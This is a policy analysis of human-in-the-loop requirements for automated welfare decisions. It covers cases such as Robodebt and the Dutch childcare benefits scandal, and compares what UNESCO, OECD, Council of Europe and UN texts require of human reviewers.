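# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI decisions in social protection

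## How welfare decisions are automated and where people take part

Social protection means public benefits and services that secure a minimum income or cover risks such as old age, sickness, disability and unemployment. Agencies in many countries now use software for some of the work behind benefit decisions, and in some schemes the software produces the decision. Under a human-in-the-loop requirement, an official must act on each case before such a decision takes effect. UNESCO, the Council of Europe, the OECD and United Nations bodies have urged governments to keep automated decisions about people's rights subject to human judgement.

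*AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) is the most recent broad survey of the field. It reports that governments are cautious, that many are running small trials, and that they use AI mostly for client support, back-office work and fraud detection. By May 2025, an EU observatory had counted 58 uses of AI in social protection by national governments, 40 by local governments and 17 by regional ones. These counts leave out much of the automation that matters to claimants because it does not involve AI.

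### The path of a claim

A worker who loses a job may apply for a means-tested benefit, which depends on income and savings. After the worker registers, the agency decides whether the claim qualifies, calculates the amount and starts to pay. Later it may check the claim for error or fraud, suspend it, or demand money back. The claimant can appeal. Countries arrange these steps differently, and few automate all of them.

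The first contact at registration is often a chatbot. The OECD found them in at least ten member countries, and Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, runs two that help people fill in applications. Claimants then upload documents such as rental contracts or bank statements, which other software reads and sorts. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* (2025) reports that Kela's platform handled over 16 million attachments in 2024 and saved an estimated 38 person-years of staff time. The platform does not determine eligibility, but sorting errors can still delay a claim. An Austrian system that forwards emails to departments is about 93% accurate, so it sends roughly one message in fourteen to the wrong department.

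Software comes closest to making the decision when it assesses eligibility. In Catalonia, a 2015 law requires energy companies to maintain a minimum supply for customers who cannot pay and who meet criteria such as low income. Each month the company sends the municipality a list of customers in arrears. Municipal staff upload it to a shared platform, which collects each household's data from several public bodies, applies the criteria and generates a pre-filled report for the company. South Africa automated the vetting of applicants for a relief grant launched in 2020, but its High Court later held the vetting system unconstitutional and the ruling is now under appeal, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

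Calculating benefits is the oldest candidate for automation because the law usually provides a formula. Software also helps choose which calculations an official reviews. After the pandemic left Canada with a backlog of employment insurance claims, the agency handling them used a model to predict the outcome of each recalculation and sort the work, so that fewer old claims needed an officer. Japan also uses AI to select claims for human review, and told the OECD that the review rate had fallen over two years. The lower rate alone does not show whether the software improved or scrutiny weakened.

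Once payments begin, agencies want to confirm that recipients are still alive. Brazil uses AI to find deceased beneficiaries more quickly, and Portugal uses face or voice recognition for proof-of-life checks on civil servants who draw their pensions abroad. A mistake in these checks can stop a living pensioner's income.

Fraud checks have caused the most trouble. The Dutch system SyRI combined data from up to 17 government databases to score residents of low-income neighbourhoods on their estimated risk of fraud, without telling them. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that the scheme violated the right to private life, as Frota (2026) of the International Labour Office recounts in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Korea's health insurer uses models to identify clinics and hospitals likely to submit fraudulent claims, and human investigators follow up.

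Suspension can follow from a fraud flag, a missed appointment or an unprocessed form. In New Zealand, thousands of people had payments wrongly suspended after a law change. In *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts*, the Public Service Association (2026), the union for the ministry's staff, blamed haste and understaffing and warned that wider automation would multiply such errors. The union has an interest in staffing levels, but by its own account people, not algorithms, processed the change that went wrong. Putting officials in a process therefore does not make it accurate.

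Debt recovery systems recalculate past entitlements to find overpayments. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2015–2019) compared benefit records with annual income from the tax office and spread that income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then nothing while on benefit would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including undeclared earnings during the months on benefit. The department sent a debt notice, and the recipient had to prove that the debt did not exist.

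People still do most of the work on appeals. The OECD mentions machine learning that identifies what makes a complaint more likely, but says agencies do not routinely use it. Robodebt also showed a weakness in relying on appeals. A tribunal ruled against the department in individual cases, but the scheme continued because nobody acted on the pattern across those cases.

### Four kinds of software

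Frota separates fixed rules, predictive scoring and machine learning, arguing that each fails differently and that claimants must contest each differently. Language models now need to be added as a fourth category.

Fixed rules in code apply a legal formula and always give the same output for the same input. At their best, anyone can check them. Portugal's social security website, for example, lets people calculate their entitlement with the formula the administration uses. Fixed rules go wrong when the code misstates the law, the data are out of date, or a person's circumstances do not fit the categories. Robodebt's income averaging did not comply with the income provisions of the Social Security Act, and the error affected every case with uneven earnings. Serbia's Social Card registry, launched in 2022, excluded an estimated 22,000 to 27,000 people from social assistance, disproportionately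 Roma and people with disabilities. Some records still listed cars that their owners had sold for scrap long before, and one kind of error was to count a donation for a funeral as income.

Predictive scoring uses past data to estimate something the agency cannot observe directly. A proxy means test, common in low- and middle-income countries, estimates a household's poverty from visible traits such as its housing. The formula can in principle be understood, but it describes averages, so households near the cut-off can fall on either side of it. Such tests wrongly exclude more than 70% of eligible people in some cases, according to research cited by Frota.

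Fraud scores can also flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones when fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 900 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, or 4,950. About 85% of the flagged claims would then be honest, even though the system correctly clears 95% of honest claims.

Machine learning finds patterns in past cases, including some that no official specified. Studies in Togo and Indonesia found it more accurate than the classical proxy tests. However, its decisions are harder to explain. An engineer can print out a model's parameters, contrary to Frota's claim that they cannot be observed at all, but the printout does not give a reason that a claimant could dispute. Models also reproduce the habits of the officials whose decisions they learn from. If an agency investigated one group more often, its records will contain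 more detected fraud in that group, and a model trained on them will direct investigators to that group again.

Officials use language models, which generate text, to assist with their work. Several British councils have tried a tool that transcribes meetings with clients, summarises them and proposes actions for the social worker to review. In the London borough of Ealing, it reportedly cut social workers' administrative time by at least 40%. The US Department of Health and Human Services uses AI to summarise documents and draft text. An AI summary can omit the one remark that determines whether a client is entitled to support, or add a fact that nobody stated, and still read smoothly. An official who sees only the summary is unlikely to notice the error.

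The label "AI" is a poor guide to how welfare decisions are automated or where people take part. The OECD counts Catalonia's fixed-rule system as AI under its broad definition, but describes Robodebt as automated "albeit not AI". A duty of human review that applied only to AI could therefore cover Catalonia's helpful reports on energy bills but miss Robodebt, one of the best-known failures in the field.

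### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The usual terms for human involvement became common in policy after April 2019, when an expert group appointed by the EU published its guidelines. The European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists three approaches to oversight. The group defined human in the loop as the ability of a person to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. Human on the loop means that a person can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. Human in command means that a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. In more recent usage, as in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), human on the loop no longer includes the design stage, and the term covers only supervisors who step in when necessary.

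If a claim is refused with a human in the loop, the refusal has no effect until an official has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the software issues refusals while a supervisor watches the results and can halt them. A human in command might be the head of the agency, who rules that software may approve claims but never refuse them. One agency can have all three arrangements. The 2019 wording refers to a capability to intervene, whereas a genuine requirement makes the official's action compulsory.

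*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) describes the weaknesses of each position. Requiring a person's input at every step creates bottlenecks, and that person may lack the information or the options to change anything. A supervisor on the loop has to keep track of what the system is doing, and one who trusts it too much will rarely step in. A person in command governs the conditions of use, but this does not ensure that anyone reviews individual files. The paper concludes that the presence of a person is not enough for control. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the European Union's own institutions, similarly calls oversight meaningful only if active involvement improves the decisions and is more than a formality.

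Germany's Federal Employment Agency uses a tool called ADEST to read job advertisements and propose entries for the placement database. The caseworker sees the original advert beside the proposals, each with a confidence score, and can accept, change or reject them. The agency rated the tool low-risk, partly because a human is in the loop. That seems fair for job adverts, since a wrong entry does little harm. The same argument would be weak for a benefit refusal, because the rating would depend on a person whose corrections nobody had yet measured and who may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output against other evidence.

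In Serbia, by contrast, social workers stayed in the process, but the semi-automated design limited their discretion to verify circumstances through home visits. They were formally in the loop but had no means of finding out that a claimant's car was scrap.

### What agencies gain and what claimants stand to lose

One argument for automation is that it saves time. Korea's workers' compensation agency automated 14 processes and saved an average of 26 minutes per claim, which adds up to the yearly workload of 41 full-time staff, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The German agency says ADEST saves over 60% of the time on a task that used to take more than ten minutes. Faster decisions help claimants without income, and staff can spend the hours saved on people with complicated cases.

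The second claim is that automation makes decisions more consistent. Catalan municipalities used to apply the energy law in different ways, but now they share criteria and data sources. Officials also have biases, and the OECD suggests that software could help detect discrimination in ambiguous cases such as disability claims or judgements about job search, though no ministry had reported using it this way. Automation can also repeat the same error across many cases, as Robodebt did.

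The most attractive promise of automation is reaching eligible people who never apply. By one estimate, more than half of eligible Catalan households were missing out on protected energy supply before automation, largely because of the paperwork. The OECD reports that the new system reduced this gap but doesn't give a figure. Using AI to find people who are missing out was still uncommon elsewhere in 2025.

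Nearly all the figures in these accounts measure processing time and documents handled, not how many decisions were right. Accuracy matters most to claimants, who cannot go to another provider. *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough* (Hickey, 2026) lists what an error means in New Zealand for someone living from payment to payment: an empty fridge, unpaid rent, no heating, missed medication and more debt. If the person is evicted, back payment months later does not undo it. In the Netherlands, the tax authority's risk profiles treated dual nationality and "foreign-sounding names" as signs of possible fraud, and nearly 26,000 families were falsely accused over childcare benefits between 2005 and 2019. Some lost their homes or jobs, and the OECD counts more than 1,000 children taken into state custody as a result.

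Of people surveyed across 27 countries in 2024, 40% thought that using AI to process applications was good for users, a quarter disagreed, and most of the rest were unsure.

### What a recommendation can and cannot do

Much of the international guidance on human oversight is soft law, which states adopt or endorse without becoming legally bound by it. A text's legal form determines what a claimant, court or auditor can do with it.

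A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it, whether it is called a convention, covenant or agreement. A declaration sets out principles and may carry political or moral force, but states do not sign or ratify it, according to the Department of Justice Canada. A recommendation is closer to policy, in that an international organisation uses it to ask governments to put particular principles into practice. For example, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021 (AlgorithmWatch, *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, 2021).

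In *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century*, Polakiewicz, speaking as legal adviser to the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, points out that the Council's recommendations use "should" where a treaty uses "shall" or "must". An agency does not break the law merely by ignoring a "should".

Such texts still matter. The OECD regards its recommendations as political commitments and expects adherents to do their best to implement them. The Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts* describes the ministers' power to ask governments what they have done about a recommendation. Governments take the texts seriously enough to record reservations against clauses they do not intend to follow.

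States choose non-binding recommendations because they need no ratification, apply to all members at once and are easier to revise than treaties as the technology changes. A recommendation can also become binding later. This happened to one on police data when the states of the Schengen border-free area wrote its principles into their convention. Polakiewicz adds that the Council of Europe's treaties on biomedicine and cybercrime both began as recommendations, and he already saw artificial intelligence following the same path.

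## What the UNESCO, Council of Europe, OECD and UN texts say

None of the main international texts on automated decisions requires an official to decide every welfare claim. Some clauses call for a person to make decisions that could cause harm that is hard to undo. Others let the claimant contact an official after the decision, and several call only for human supervision of the system as a whole. "Human oversight" can mean any of these, so an agency that promises it may not be promising that an official will review a claimant's case.

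Concern about removing officials from decisions came before most of the texts. In *Extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2019) warned the UN General Assembly about new forms of government that "remove discretion from human decision makers". Philip Alston, an independent expert who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, drew on some 60 submissions from governments, academics and civil society. Software was increasingly calculating and paying benefits without a caseworker. In Australia, jobseekers who failed to meet an obligation could lose payments automatically. Sweden had to reverse its employment service's system for jobseekers because as many as 15% of the system's decisions were probably wrong.

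Alston's Canadian example is evidence that keeping staff is not a sufficient safeguard. Ontario automated its eligibility decisions in 2014, and a year later the province's auditor reported 1,132 cases of errors in eligibility or payment amounts, involving about C$140 million. Caseworkers were still in place, but they reportedly resorted to subterfuge to get claimants fair treatment, which suggests that they had no open way to correct the system.

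Alston wrote as an expert, and no government had to agree to his report. He wanted regulation grounded in human rights law and distrusted codes of ethics, because the technology industry could interpret their open-ended terms to suit itself. The texts that governments have adopted are more closely tied to human rights law than the industry codes he had in mind, since they refer to existing treaties, but many of their terms are also open-ended.

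### Software and decisions within scope

The Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers* (2021) is the only one of these texts that governments adopted specifically for welfare decisions. It addresses the risks of "computer-assisted or AI-enabled decision making by public authorities" in social services, so it also covers software that does not use AI, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme or a caseworker's spreadsheet. Nearly every benefit decision now involves a computer, and ministers could hardly have required a separate human check on all of them.

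The wording narrows towards the end of the declaration. People affected by either kind of decision are to receive an explanation, but the declaration sets minimum content for it only when the decision is "informed or made by an AI system". On a literal reading, someone with a Robodebt notice would be due an explanation, but not necessarily one that would let them challenge the debt. The ministers probably did not intend this. A drafter who borrows from the declaration should use the broader phrase throughout.

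The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) covers "algorithmic systems", which include software that sorts, classifies, prioritises, recommends or decides, whether or not it learns. Its definition of high risk includes decisions with serious consequences for individuals and situations where people have no alternative to the system. Most benefit decisions would meet both criteria, the second because a claimant cannot take the claim to another agency.

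The remaining texts cover only AI. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, gives no single definition of AI. It describes systems that can learn and perform cognitive tasks, and its list of methods includes scheduling, search and reasoning from coded knowledge as well as machine learning. An elaborate rules engine might therefore count as AI, but a formula that divides annual income by 26 fortnights almost certainly does not.

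The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) classifies a system as AI if it infers from its input how to generate an output. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, now endorse the recommendation's principles. The Council of Europe drew on the same definition for its later work. Its human rights steering committee, the CDDH, repeats the definition in the *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and contrasts AI with simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people.

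Even the CDDH had trouble keeping to that distinction. The handbook's British example of AI in welfare is a court case in which Universal Credit claimants successfully challenged an automated method of calculating their payments. As the handbook describes it, the method looks like arithmetic under fixed rules. A benefits office deciding whether its software counts as AI will face the same difficulty, and it has an interest in deciding that the software doesn't.

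The texts also cover different welfare decisions. The declaration refers to the "management, attribution or revocation" of entitlements, where attribution means award. This clearly covers refusals and withdrawals. The declaration does not mention debt recovery, although "management" could include it, and a fraud flag is arguably not yet a decision about an entitlement. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026), on equality and AI, lists social services, housing and welfare among the fields where AI can keep people from a benefit they are entitled to. The OECD's recommendation mentions social protection only as support for workers whom AI displaces.

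### A person before the harm is done

UNESCO's paragraph 26 comes closest to a human-in-the-loop rule. An agency should first justify using AI at all, by showing that the method suits a legitimate aim, respects human rights and rests on rigorous science. Where the impact of a decision is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", or where life and death may be at stake, "final human determination should apply".

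UNESCO's paragraph 26 can be read to cover stopping someone's benefit, because it refers to the impact of the decision, and a missed payment may lead to eviction. An agency could argue that the decision is reversible, because it can restore the payment and add the arrears. The Council of Europe's declaration supports the first reading. Its preamble warns that when authorities enforce decisions too quickly, damage can persist "even if a mistake is remedied promptly", and it lists destitution, extreme poverty and homelessness as possible results. The CDDH adds that errors in welfare can be fatal for some of the most vulnerable people, so some benefit decisions also fall within the life-and-death part of UNESCO's clause.

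I would not apply this to every payment, since a week's delay to a small supplement does not usually cause lasting harm. The declaration cites an earlier recommendation on people in extreme hardship, which says everyone should have an enforceable right to food, clothing, shelter and basic medical care. That list offers a workable threshold, because refusing or suspending a benefit that pays for those things does harm that is hard to reverse.

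The word "final" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a person takes the last step before the decision has effect, or that a person has the last word if the claimant appeals, by which time the rent may be months overdue. The purpose of the clause favours the first meaning, since a determination that comes after irreversible harm cannot prevent it, but UNESCO's wording does not settle the point. The phrase "are understood to have" also leaves open who judges in advance that the harm will be hard to reverse.

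Paragraph 36 is more permissive. It says that people may sometimes choose to rely on AI because it works well, and that they may cede control "in limited contexts" so long as the choice to do so remains theirs. A minister who made that choice once, when approving a system, could cite this to justify its automated refusals. The only exception in paragraph 36 is for life and death decisions, and it applies only "as a rule". The exception in paragraph 26 is wider. The two paragraphs are consistent if paragraph 36 gives a general permission and paragraph 26 withdraws it where harm is hard to undo, which seems the most sensible reading. UNESCO acknowledges elsewhere that its principles may conflict in practice and asks for such conflicts to be assessed in context.

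The Council of Europe's 2020 recommendation goes further than adding a reviewer. States should require the refusal of certain systems where deployment creates a high risk of irreversible damage, or where the software is so opaque that human control becomes impractical. If an impact assessment finds serious risks to human rights that nobody can mitigate, no public authority should use the system. Refusing opaque systems has an advantage over UNESCO's approach, because a human determination is worth little if the person making it cannot tell how the system reached its output.

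By contrast, the declaration does not specify how to protect people. It draws attention to the need for "effective arrangements" that protect vulnerable people from serious or irreparable harm. These could include human review before a suspension, continued payment until the agency has resolved the query, or an emergency grant. The last two do not need an official to examine each decision, and continued payment may be the better protection for a claimant with no savings.

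### People who watch the system

Much of the oversight described in these texts does not involve reviewing individual claims. Under paragraph 35 of the UNESCO text, states should ensure it is always possible to attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". A ministry is a legal entity, so naming it can satisfy this clause even if no official is named. The paragraph also defines human oversight to include "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate", as well as oversight by individuals. Oversight by parliamentary committees, auditors and data protection authorities could all count.

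In paragraph 62, UNESCO lists welfare, along with law enforcement, employment, health care and other areas, as a use of AI that is sensitive for human rights. It asks for a mechanism through which oversight authorities can monitor the social and economic impact of the systems that states acquire, but it does not ask that humans make welfare decisions. An authority could do this monitoring well with statistics and audits, without reviewing any individual claim. In the next paragraph, on courts, UNESCO asks states to uphold "the principle of human oversight" when judges use AI. Paragraph 62 makes no similar request for benefit officers, although the general principle still applies to them.

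Monitoring of this kind is useful because a body with access to all of Robodebt's results could have spotted the error that separate appeals never stopped. UNESCO also asks public authorities to assess whether AI is appropriate before they adopt it, and to prohibit its use if it would breach the state's human rights obligations. None of these measures assigns a specific official to each claimant.

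The declaration's position falls between overseeing the system as a whole and reviewing each case. Ministers warn of risks to human rights "when no qualified supervision is guaranteed", and separately point to the need for human oversight of "decisions". The second phrase comes closer to addressing individual claims than anything in UNESCO's paragraph 62. But decisions can be overseen by checking a sample, and the ministers did not ask for a check on each one.

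The declaration also leaves "qualified" undefined. A supervisor might know benefits law but not the software, or the reverse. The declaration does call for regularly improving the knowledge and skills of the people who use these systems, and the 2020 recommendation asks for staff trained in human rights and non-discrimination as well as in technical review. Together, these clauses suggest that a data science qualification alone would not be enough, and I doubt that long service in a benefits office would be either.

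The OECD's clauses are the most general. They say that those who develop, deploy or operate AI should have safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", appropriate to the context. An agency could have this capacity and never use it. The 2024 revision added that mechanisms should exist to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's background note says this happens "by human interaction", but the clause that governments adopted omits those words. The power to switch off a system is also a poor substitute for the power to change a single refusal, because a manager will not shut down a national benefits platform over an error in one claimant's income.

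By 2026 the Council of Europe was asking for "meaningful human oversight". The word "meaningful" implies that oversight can be token, but the recommendation does not define it. The ministers tied this oversight to identifying, preventing and combating discrimination. That involves comparing how the system treats different groups, whereas checking a claim involves confirming that one claimant's income, rent and household are right. A reviewer who looked only for unequal treatment by sex or ethnicity might have passed Robodebt's income averaging. The recommendation separately asks for human oversight of all AI systems that significantly affect human rights, and does not limit that oversight to discrimination.

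The CDDH's handbook is more specific about what the person should do. It calls for human oversight of AI in social services to ensure "the critical evaluation of AI outputs". A footnote adds that human involvement alone is not enough to neutralise discrimination, and cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In that case, civil servants manually reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, but had no information about why the system had scored them so highly.

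### An official the claimant can reach

UNESCO's paragraph 38, under the heading of transparency, gives the clearest description of a reviewer's power. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated member of staff who is "able to review and correct the decision". A call centre that can only read out the system's reasons would not comply, because its staff could not correct the decision.

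The official in paragraph 38 acts only if the claimant comes forward. Many people will not, because they do not know the decision was wrong or are too exhausted to contest it. To address this, UNESCO asks that people be fully informed whenever AI has contributed to a decision. Paragraph 40 adds that a meaningful explanation should accompany the decision unless its effect is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. An agency might call a suspension of benefits temporary and omit the explanation, even though a temporary loss of income can have permanent effects.

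The Council of Europe's 2020 recommendation goes further than UNESCO in one respect. People who contest a determination should have a hearing, a thorough review and "the possibility to obtain a non-automated decision". This right "may not be waived", so an agency should not be able to remove it through a tick-box on the application form. States should also ensure that adequately trained staff are available to review the case competently and take effective action. These are probably the most useful clauses in all the texts for a claimant facing a wrong refusal.

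"Non-automated" still needs a definition. If an official reconsiders a refusal with the original risk score on the screen and agrees with it, a person has made the second decision, but the software may have determined it. If the official instead works from the claimant's documents and never sees the score, the second decision is clearly non-automated. The recommendation allows either arrangement, and a designer should choose between them openly.

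Under the same recommendation, independent institutions should monitor the number and type of challenges to a system. States should use the results to correct the system or stop using it, as well as to remedy the individual case. If Australia had followed such a rule, the tribunal decisions against Robodebt would have counted as evidence about the whole scheme.

Other texts offer the claimant less. Under the OECD's recommendation, people adversely affected by an AI system should receive information that enables them to challenge "its output". In welfare, that output may be a risk score, while the harm comes from an official's later decision to refuse the benefit. The OECD does not specify who hears the challenge. The declaration refers more generally to asserting rights and seeking remedies. In the 2026 recommendation, ministers call for appeal and redress where people suspect discrimination,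 and encourage fast-track procedures with interim decisions in urgent cases. A quick interim decision would matter greatly to someone about to lose their home, but a claimant whose benefit stopped because of an arithmetic error would have to show that discrimination was involved.

### How strong the wording is

States apply UNESCO's recommendation "on a voluntary basis", and the Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* describes the Council of Europe's text on equality and AI as legally non-binding. The wording still varies in strength. Governments that "should ensure" a result are asked to bring it about, while those that "are encouraged to" act are asked to try, and those that "should consider" acting are asked only to think about it. UNESCO uses "must" mainly where it restates human rights obligations that states already have, and also for the rule that ultimate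 responsibility always lies with a natural or legal person.

The declaration fits welfare better than any of the other texts, but it has the weakest main verb, since the ministers only draw the attention of states to certain risks and needs. Its list also contains one of the strongest verbs in the set, in the statement that an explanation "shall be delivered" to those concerned. I would not build a legal argument on that "shall", because everything in the list depends on the softer verb that introduces it.

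According to the Council of Europe, a drafting group prepared the handbook over five meetings between September 2024 and October 2025 to help officials apply treaties that already bind their governments. It creates no obligations of its own. The treaties give governments wide discretion over welfare. The European Court of Human Rights generally accepts a state's social policy unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation", but it requires very weighty reasons for differences in treatment based on race, sex, nationality or disability. An agency therefore runs a greater legal risk if its unreviewed software discriminates than if it merely makes mistakes.

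| Text | Addressee | Decisions covered | Strength of the verb | Who the human is | When they act | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alston, 2019 | UN General Assembly and governments | Digital welfare systems | An expert's recommendations | Caseworkers and other decision makers | Absent from many of the decisions described | Discretion |
| OECD, 2019, amended 2024 | Adhering governments and all AI actors | AI outputs in any field | "Should", often "as appropriate" | Unspecified | Unspecified | Override, repair or decommission the system |
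| Council of Europe, recommendation of 2020 | Governments, with guidance for companies | Algorithmic systems, learning or not | "Should", with a right that "may not be waived" | Adequately trained staff | When someone contests a decision | Review it and offer a non-automated decision |
| Council of Europe, declaration of 2021 | Member states | Computer-assisted or AI-enabled management, award or revocation of benefits | "Draws the attention" | A "qualified" supervisor | Unspecified | Reduce or avoid errors |
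| UNESCO, paragraph 26 | Member states and AI actors | AI decisions with effects that are hard to reverse | "Should apply" | Unspecified | At the "final" determination | Decide |
| UNESCO, paragraph 38 | Member states and AI actors | Decisions affecting rights and freedoms | "Should" | A designated member of staff | After the decision, at the person's request | Review and correct it |
| UNESCO, paragraph 62 | Member states that acquire AI systems | AI in welfare and other sensitive fields | "Should provide" | Oversight authorities | Unspecified | Monitor social and economic impact |
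| Council of Europe, handbook of 2026 | Officials and policymakers | AI in social services | Guidance on existing treaties | Welfare professionals | When they assess the system's output | Evaluate it critically and depart from it |
| Council of Europe, recommendation of 2026 | Governments | AI with a significant impact on human rights, including in welfare | "Should ensure" | Unspecified | Unspecified | Identify, prevent and combat discrimination |

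Only three rows identify a person who handles individual cases and can plausibly change the result. Under UNESCO's paragraph 38 and the 2020 recommendation, that person acts only after the claimant objects. The third row is the handbook, which is guidance.

### Whether every case needs a person

The best argument for having a person decide every case combines several texts. Together they make a good case for having an official decide before an agency cuts off someone's means of living. UNESCO calls for a final human determination where harm is hard to reverse, and welfare errors can cause destitution, which is hard to reverse. The declaration calls for human oversight of the decisions themselves. The CDDH writes that AI systems in social services "should not replace human judgment".

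The requirements for human involvement do not extend to every decision. An automated approval of the full amount rarely does the claimant irreversible harm, so UNESCO's paragraph 26 would not normally apply to it. The right to obtain a non-automated decision on request would also make little sense if a person always had to make the first decision. The 2020 recommendation asks states to hold public debates about the areas of public services in which algorithms may not make decisions. Governments would not need to debate this for welfare if they had already agreed that a person must decide each claim.

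Read in context, the CDDH's sentence about human judgment warns against support tools that in practice make the decisions. It does not set a rule for how many claims an official must see. The sentence follows a statement that AI systems are, in most cases, designed to support professionals. The handbook then points out that those professionals may lack the time or resources to disagree with the system, or may be reluctant to do so.

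Two imaginary agencies show how much the wording leaves open. Both suspend housing support when a claimant's declared income does not match tax records. At the first, software suspends the payment immediately and sends a letter with the reason and the direct number of a trained officer, who can restore the payment the same day. At the second, an officer must confirm each suspension before it takes effect, but sees only a warning flag and has one minute per case.

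The first agency does well under UNESCO's paragraph 38 and provides much of the right to contest set out in the 2020 recommendation. It has a problem under paragraph 26, because a claimant who does not open the letter could lose their home before anyone has looked at the case. The second agency can say that a human made every final determination, but it would fail the handbook's test of critical evaluation because one minute is too short to evaluate a flag. Its claimants may also have no one to call.

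Which agency treats people better depends on information that none of the texts require, such as how many flags are wrong, how many claimants call, and how often the second agency's officers refuse to confirm. A national rule can at least clarify the timing and power of a "final human determination" by stating that a suspension has no effect until a named officer has examined the claimant's file, and that the officer may reject the suspension. An auditor can then check whether the requirement was met.

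## Deciding which decisions need a person

A rule that gives a named officer the final say must still specify which decisions it covers, and few agencies have enough officers to review every decision. Sweden's social insurance agency issues about 65–71% of parental benefit decisions with no human involvement, according to *Rule-based versus AI-driven benefits allocation*, an article on EU law. Finland's Kela is buying a system for almost €600 million that should raise the share of its decisions that are automated from about 20% to about 80%, according to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), an unofficial translation of Finnish public broadcasting news.

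An agency can work out which decisions need a person by asking whether it could undo the harm from a mistake, whether the decision goes against the claimant, whether the law leaves room for judgment, and whether the facts are reliable.

### Four tests

UNESCO's call for a "final human determination" depends on whether harm is reversible. Dutch administrative law has a more practical version of this test, which the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explained to the finance ministry in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). Dutch agencies can normally make decisions about money without hearing the person first, but only if a later objection can fully undo the damage from a mistake. The software therefore has to detect cases where an objection might come too late. An official has to handle a case where an unexpected demand for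 payment is due soon and is large for the person's income and savings, because it may force the person to take steps that no refund can reverse.

Under this approach, an €800 demand could be automatic for one household but need a person for another. An agency that pays means-tested benefits can skip checking claimants' savings, because they qualified by having limited means.

Adverse decisions are easier to identify, because software can check whether it has granted everything the claimant asked for. A claimant who receives the full amount has nothing to contest. An award for less than the claim is partly a refusal, so agencies should count it as one.

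One test for whether a decision needs a person is whether it involves discretion. The argument is that an official adds nothing when the law leaves nothing to weigh. The Dutch legislature's examples of decisions without discretion were awarding child benefit and adjusting student finance when a parent's income changes. A hardship payment does involve discretion, because someone has to decide what is reasonable. The test works less well when the rule is fixed but the facts are open to dispute. For example, software can instantly apply a fixed lower rate for couples, but it may have no good evidence that two people sharing an address are a couple.

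The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens distinguishes between two systems that single out the same sum of money. The first does so because a statutory rate begins at that sum, so it applies the law to an established fact. The second does so because people with that sum often make mistakes, so it applies a general assumption to someone who may have made none. Under EU law, the second counts as profiling when it uses personal data to evaluate someone. The authority also expects a person to handle the case if the agency may hold relevant information that the software cannot take into account, such as a letter on the claimant's file.

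The tests can conflict. Kela automates decisions only if the issues are "completely indisputable", yet the decisions it automates include cancelling certain benefits when a claimant does not answer a request for information. The rule involves no discretion, but the cancellation is adverse and possibly hard to reverse. The claimant may be in hospital or may never have received the letter, so an official should try to reach them first.

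Kela also cancels benefits automatically when a register shows that the recipient has died or reached an age limit. An official would usually have nothing to add to these decisions. But registers can be wrong, so the agency needs a way to restore payment on the day a recipient calls to report an error.

### Software approves, people refuse

Many agencies could avoid much of this sorting by allowing software to approve a claim but only a person to refuse one. Officials would then spend their time on the decisions that could hurt someone. Finland's land survey, Maanmittauslaitos, works this way. Its *Automated decision-making* explains that an officer takes over if the application needs more information or the decision would be negative. Kela awards student aid automatically when the award matches the application.

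The Dutch tax administration has a similar "green lane". Its software runs every tax return through selection rules, some based on assumptions, such as that first-time homeowners often make mistakes. Returns that trigger no rule become assessments automatically, and officials can examine the rest. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted this arrangement. Although profiling determines which returns avoid a check, the automatic assessment uses the taxpayer's own figures and data from banks or employers. When an official examines a return, they check whether the assumption behind the rule holds for that taxpayer.

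The weakness of the design is the queue for an official. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a week and everyone waits two weeks. Software then starts to approve 700 of them immediately, and managers cut staff until officials can decide only 250 of the remaining 300. If the queue starts empty, it grows to 1,000 claims after 20 weeks, and a new claim takes four weeks to reach the front. The agency can announce that the average wait across all claims has fallen by 40%, to 1.2 weeks, even though people whose claims the software did not approve wait twice as long as before.

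Those people are likely to include claimants with irregular earnings, missing documents or unusual households. Many will be eligible, and for them a delay amounts to a temporary refusal with no letter to appeal against. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did not regard extra time and effort, or a later assessment, as a significant effect on a taxpayer. That is reasonable for most tax returns, but it would be a poor precedent for a first benefit payment to someone with no other income.

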